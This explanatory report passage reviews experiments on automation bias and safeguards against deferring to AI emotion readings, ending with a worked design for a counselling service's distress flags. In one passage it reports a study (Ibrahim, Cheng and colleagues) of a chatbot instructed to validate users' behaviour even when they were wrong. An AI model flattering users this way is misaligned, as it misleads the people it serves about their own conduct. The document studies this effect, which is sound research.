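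Applicants rarely have the records they would need. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. That helps an applicant understand how the software arrived at a score of 40, but not how much weight the recruiter gave that score. Article 86 of the AI Act comes closer because it gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. But the deployer provides the explanation, and a recruiter who sincerely believes she used the score only as a hint may be wrong.

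## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

An organisation that wants its staff to make decisions themselves rather than defer to the score can redesign most of the process or just add a line of text to the screen. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts most remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. Making people weigh the evidence takes more time and usually means changing more of the process.

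### Leaving the reading out

People can't be swayed by a reading they never see. Leaving the reading out is the right choice where the law bans it, as in European workplaces, and where it deserves almost no weight. It deserves almost none when the vendor has no evidence that the readings match what people report feeling, or when the software reacts to the same signs as the staff and they interpret those signs better. Leaving it out is also often right when staff can ask people how they feel. A nurse at a bedside can find out whether a patient is in pain faster by asking than by checking the software's label.

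Collins cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This result supports leaving out the AI's reading only if the person is the better judge. If the software is better, it supports giving the person less influence.

The drawback is that staff lose whatever help the reading would have given. An organisation can estimate this loss by running the software for a while without showing staff its readings, then comparing those readings and the staff's own judgements with what callers say they felt.

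### Letting people judge first

In most workplaces, the AI gives its reading first and a person then confirms or changes it. If the person instead records a judgement before seeing the AI's reading, the reading can't influence that first judgement. The organisation can then compare the first and final judgements to calculate how much weight the person gives the AI.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge criminal cases more accurately before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases. Each case had seven witness statements pointing towards either guilt or innocence, and participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. One group judged before seeing the assessment of a supposed AI system, and the other judged afterwards. The AI was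 right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. On the third, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment.

This gap shows how much harm wrong advice can do. It does not show that judging first prevents that harm, because the people who judged first had not yet seen any advice on that case. When they then saw the assessment and could confirm or change it, 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, and the difference was not significant. Of the 150 people, 25 accepted the AI's wrong answer and another 67 settled on "medium". Some of those 67 would probably have chosen "medium" anyway, but a company that counted only accepted errors would have missed much of the AI's influence.

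The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements. The AI was wrong about three cases. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI indicated guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 28.2 for people who had seen the AI's assessment. When the statements pointed to guilt but the AI indicated innocence, the averages were 79.8 for those who judged first and 70.8 for the others. The advantage of judging first again disappeared when people answered with the AI's assessment in front of them and could confirm or change it. Of those who had judged first, 31.3% got all three of these cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

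Other research is more favourable to having people answer before they see the advice. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people chose which ingredient of a meal to replace. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice did better than those who saw it first, although the advice influenced both groups. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate.

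Judging first can also make people ignore good advice. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2023) used clips from the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants talk briefly and then each choose to split or steal a prize averaging over £13,000. Almost all say they will split, but 46% steal. An algorithm predicted their choices from their facial expressions, voices and words, and from details such as their age and the size of the prize. About 600 people watched 20 clips each and estimated the chance that the contestant would steal. Two groups also saw flags on four clips, marking contestants the algorithm rated very likely to steal or very likely to split. Three of the four flags were right.

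| | No flags | Flag after the clip | Flag before the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in estimated chance of stealing between "likely to steal" and "likely to split" clips | 6 points | 16 points | 38 points |
| Correct predictions on these clips | 52% | 55% | 64% |

Someone who always followed the flags would have scored 75%, so people who saw them after the clip gave them far too little weight. People who saw the flags first spent just as long on the clips, so they were not simply skipping the work. Those who saw the flags later only had to think of a guess first, without writing it down, and writing it down might have made them stick to it more.

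Whether staff should judge a caller's emotion before or after seeing the software's reading depends on which is more accurate. Staff who are more accurate than the software should judge first. If the software is more accurate, judging first keeps staff's views independent but may reduce accuracy. The organisation could then combine the first judgement and the reading itself, using weights based on earlier cases. But the decision would then be made by a formula, which has legal consequences.

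Judging first protects people only from the reading they are about to see, so it does not stop drift over repeated use. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the network's answer, yet their first answers still drifted towards its bias. A handler who sees the panel's reading after every call learns what it tends to show, and her first judgement can become a prediction of the panel's reading. Her ratings will then need less correction, which a manager could mistake for growing agreement between two independent judgements. To counter this, she needs regular feedback from callers' own reports, not just from the software.

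### Showing only confident readings

Under selective prediction, a system shows its output only when that output is likely to be right, and otherwise leaves the judgement to the person. Designers often assume that people who see no output will decide as they would without the system. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians.

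Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. The other group saw a message that the model was deferring to them wherever its score was wrong, and in a few places where it was right, to imitate an imperfect filter. The results below are for the conditions that the filter picked out:

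| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed cases. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it might not mean that. Missed cases rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, because the study was too small to formally compare subgroups. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, which might explain the difference.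 The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the rise in missed cases.

The filter in this experiment used the patients' known diagnoses. In practice, a filter has to rely on the system's own confidence, which is a weaker guide. In the *Golden Balls* study, the algorithm was right for 66% of all contestants and 74% of those it was most confident about. Confidence may help even less with emotion readings, because a system can read an expression with high confidence and still be wrong about the feeling behind it. A program would probably have labeled the children smiling over their broken sunglasses as happy, with very high confidence.

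Hiding doubtful readings therefore suits decisions where a false alarm is worse than a missed case, such as whether to end a call because the caller seems abusive. It is riskier in a service meant to detect distress, because a missing reading can reassure someone who should be worried.

### Requiring a reason before agreeing

If staff have to explain their decision whether they agree or disagree with a reading, agreeing is no longer quicker, and they have to look at the case. The evidence that this works is thin. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had 93 people, mostly psychology students, choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and for each job it overrated two and underrated one. The researchers told one group that they were responsible for the decision under data protection law and would have to answer questions about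 their reasoning afterwards. This group checked the applicants' details no more than a control group did, and its choices were no better.

The experiment doesn't rule out that a stricter rule would help, because having to explain your decisions at the end is a weaker requirement than having to write something before each agreement. Kupfer and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people perform better when they are accountable for how they reach a decision, but not when they are accountable for the outcome. This suggests asking "What did the caller say that fits this reading, and what doesn't fit?" instead of "Why do you agree?", since the second question encourages people to look only for signs that the reading is right.

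Having handlers write reasons takes time and leads them to reject some good advice. At 30 seconds per reason, a handler who sees 60 readings a day would spend half an hour writing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe an earlier test of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an output, for example by making them wait. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on correct advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a manager who goes by staff satisfaction might remove the most effective safeguard.

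### Explaining the reading

An explanation shows what a reading is based on so that people can notice when the basis is poor, but it often just makes them more willing to agree. *Adjust for Trust* cites research in which people tended to believe plausible-sounding explanations without examining them closely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement. In that paper's own experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars, and some also saw separate AI assessments based on the photographs and on the technical details. They followed the overall advice more often when the two assessments agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time either way. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change how often people followed the advice. A panel showing "voice: angry" beside "words: angry"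 could be persuasive in the same way, even if the agreement is weak evidence that the caller is angry.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check an explanation when checking is worth the effort. In their five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers on hard mazes but made no difference on easy ones, and they helped more when they were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

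Emotion readings are harder to check than maze solutions. A route through a maze is right if it reaches the exit. If a panel lists a loud voice and fast speech as the reasons for an "angry" reading, the handler can quickly confirm both, but the man may only be shouting to be heard over a drill. The explanation helps her check the outward signs, which the software may well have measured correctly, but not whether they mean he is angry.

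Two experiments have tested explanations of facial-expression software. In the smaller one, *I think you need help! Here's why* (Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues, 2024), 20 people played a navigation game while a camera read their faces. The game offered a hint whenever they seemed surprised or showed a negative emotion. Half the players watched a five-minute video explaining which expressions and facial movements counted, and could look up the reasons for any reading. The players given explanations triggered 2.76 hints per game, compared with 0.66 for the others, and had fewer collisions (0.32 against 0.99). They also trusted the system more and followed its suggested moves more often.

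These players had learned how to make the right face. That helped them in the game, but a job applicant who knew what the software looks for could do the same. The software was also reading the players themselves, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation helps a handler reject a wrong reading of someone else.

In the larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025), 280 people looked at 28 pictures of faces. For each face, they named the emotion and guessed what the program would call it. The program was right about half of the pictures. Explanations based on facial movements, such as "inner brow raised, lips parted", made people better at telling when the program's answer would match their own. Three common methods that highlight parts of the picture did not improve this.

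Participants never saw the program's answer during the test, so they had no wrong reading to resist. The correct answers were the labels in the picture collection, not what the people pictured had reported feeling. The results suggest that naming facial movements works better than highlighting parts of the face, but they don't suggest that either would stop a handler from following the program when it wrongly reads someone as angry.

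### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to add, but they seem to change what people think of a system more than how they use its output. In the hiring experiment, Kupfer and colleagues told another group that similar systems had made errors and asked them to check all relevant information. For the first job, this group opened about 15 pages of detailed applicant information, compared with 8 in the control group. People who opened more of these pages generally chose better. Yet the warned group did not choose significantly more of the right applicants (4.39 out of 5 against 4.10 for the first job, and 4.39 against 4.46 for the second), though the control group's high scores left little room for improvement. The warned group did rate their own decisions higher, so a warning may increase confidence without improving the decision.

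In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. Neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or whether they intended to repair the conflict.

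The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. With the warnings, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as the chatbot's perceived objectivity. The data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.2, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect on how people judged themselves, but clearly not a large one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change. A chatbot that tells someone "you sound hurt" could have the same effect.

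More specific information does not guarantee a better result. Rhue's labellers had measures of how fair each system was, and still didn't correct for its bias against particular groups.

Letting people experience a system's errors may work better than telling them that errors happen. Kupfer and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people who had encountered a system's errors checked it more afterwards. But people have to notice the errors, and many of Beck and colleagues' participants may not have. A trainer should therefore reveal the right answer each time, which for emotion readings requires recordings of people who later reported what they felt. General teaching about AI is not a substitute. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which a short lesson failed to reduce reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

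Training sessions usually include more system errors than ordinary work does. If the system is wrong in half of the training examples and the trainer doesn't say how often it errs in practice, staff may distrust it even if it is normally right nine times out of ten.

### Which safeguards have evidence from emotion tasks

Most of this evidence comes from other fields, so an organisation should treat each safeguard as something to test and watch for signs that it is failing:

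| Safeguard | Tested on an emotion task? | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the reading out | Not against people's own reports of their feelings | In a silent run, the software finds distressed people whom staff miss |
| Judging first | Glickman and Sharot used this order, but no group saw the AI's answer first | First judgements move towards the system's usual answer |
| Showing only confident readings | No, extrapolated from medical treatment | Staff miss more cases when the panel is blank than they did before it existed |
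| Requiring reasons | No, extrapolated from hiring and other decisions | Staff paste in stock phrases or repeat the label |
| Explaining the reading | Yes, with facial expressions, but not on rejecting a visible wrong reading of someone else | Staff accept more wrong readings as well as more right ones |
| Warnings | Partly: Subramanya and colleagues' participants disagreed more with a model after hearing it had done badly, but not necessarily in the right places | Staff feel surer of their decisions but catch no more errors |
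| Training with visible errors | Everyone in Nahulanthran and colleagues' 2025 experiment saw right and wrong examples, so its effect is unknown | Staff reject right readings as often as wrong ones |

### A counselling service that wants distress flags

Suppose a counselling service receives 1,000 first messages a week, 50 of them from people in acute distress, and a message can wait all day for a reply. A vendor offers software that flags 80% of the distressed writers and 10% of the others, so each week it would correctly flag 40 people and wrongly flag 95. The software analyses only typed words, so it falls outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition, but it may still be high-risk if the service handles emergencies.

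The service decides not to show the flags to its counsellors. They read the same words as the software, so a flag would give them little independent evidence, and they can write back with questions. But the software can scan every waiting message at once, which counsellors can't, so the service uses the flags only to decide which messages they read first. A counsellor still reads every message the same day.

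If all the flagged messages came first, counsellors would soon realise that anything at the top had a flag. Suppose 200 messages, 27 of them flagged, are waiting each morning, and the team reads 25 an hour. To prevent counsellors from spotting the flagged messages, the service mixes them with 27 others chosen at random, puts this group first, and leaves the rest in random order. Compared with reading all 200 in random order, counsellors reach a flagged message nearly three hours sooner on average and an unflagged one about 27 minutes later. Each week, 40 distressed people are reached sooner because their messages were flagged, while 10 whose messages were not flagged wait the extra 27 minutes on average.

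To find out which writers are distressed, counsellors ask everyone who writes in how they are feeling. Some won't answer or will play down their distress, so the service will undercount it. If after three months the software has flagged fewer than half of the distressed people in any sizeable group, such as those writing in a second language, the service will stop sorting messages by flag, because the sorting would be making most distressed people in that group wait longer.

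**Judging first.** Each counsellor marks a message "urgent", "not urgent" or "can't tell" without knowing whether it has a flag. If she marks a flagged message "not urgent", a second counsellor reads it, also without knowing about the flag. This adapts a proposal by Agudo and colleagues to use AI as a second opinion and have other people examine the disagreements.

Suppose counsellors recognise 80% of distressed writers and mistakenly mark 5% of the others as urgent, and their errors are independent of the software's. Then 98 flagged messages a week go to a second reader, 8 of them from distressed people. With 22 unflagged messages mixed in to hide which ones were flagged, second readings take five hours a week at two and a half minutes each. If the counsellors and the software miss the same people, the second readers will find far fewer than 8. If, after three months, second readings have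 found fewer than one distressed person a week, the service will drop second readings and use the five hours to answer messages sooner.

**Showing only confident readings.** The software could also mark messages it was confident about as "low distress". The service rejects this because counsellors might skim messages with that label. They might also skim after the first 54 messages of the day, because they may work out that everything left is unflagged. The 27 random messages in the first batch provide a fair comparison. If counsellors recognise distressed writers clearly less often among the later messages, the service will go back to random order. Only about 20 distressed writers will be among the early random messages over three months, so this check can detect only a large difference.

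**Requiring reasons.** The service requires only second readers to give a reason, which they do by quoting the sentence in the message that decided the matter. Each quotation takes 20 seconds, which adds 40 minutes a week. After three months, a supervisor will read 50 of the quotations, and the service will drop the requirement if most of them don't help her understand the decision.

**Explaining the reading.** Highlighting the phrases that triggered a flag would reveal the flag and draw counsellors' eyes to those phrases. It would also save little effort, because most messages can be read in full in the time it would take to check the highlights. The service would reconsider if people began sending messages several pages long.

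**Warnings and training.** A warning on the screen would do little, because counsellors see no flags. Instead, they attend a training session with 80 old messages, half of them from people who later said they had been in acute distress. The trainer shows them which messages the software got wrong and tells them that it will fail to flag about ten distressed people a week.

Three months later, the counsellors judge another 80 messages of similar difficulty. If the share of distressed writers they recognise has fallen from 80% to 70% or below, the service will switch the software off, even if waiting times have improved. With ten counsellors judging 40 messages from distressed writers each time, a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The service writes down all these limits before it starts, so nobody can change them after seeing the results.
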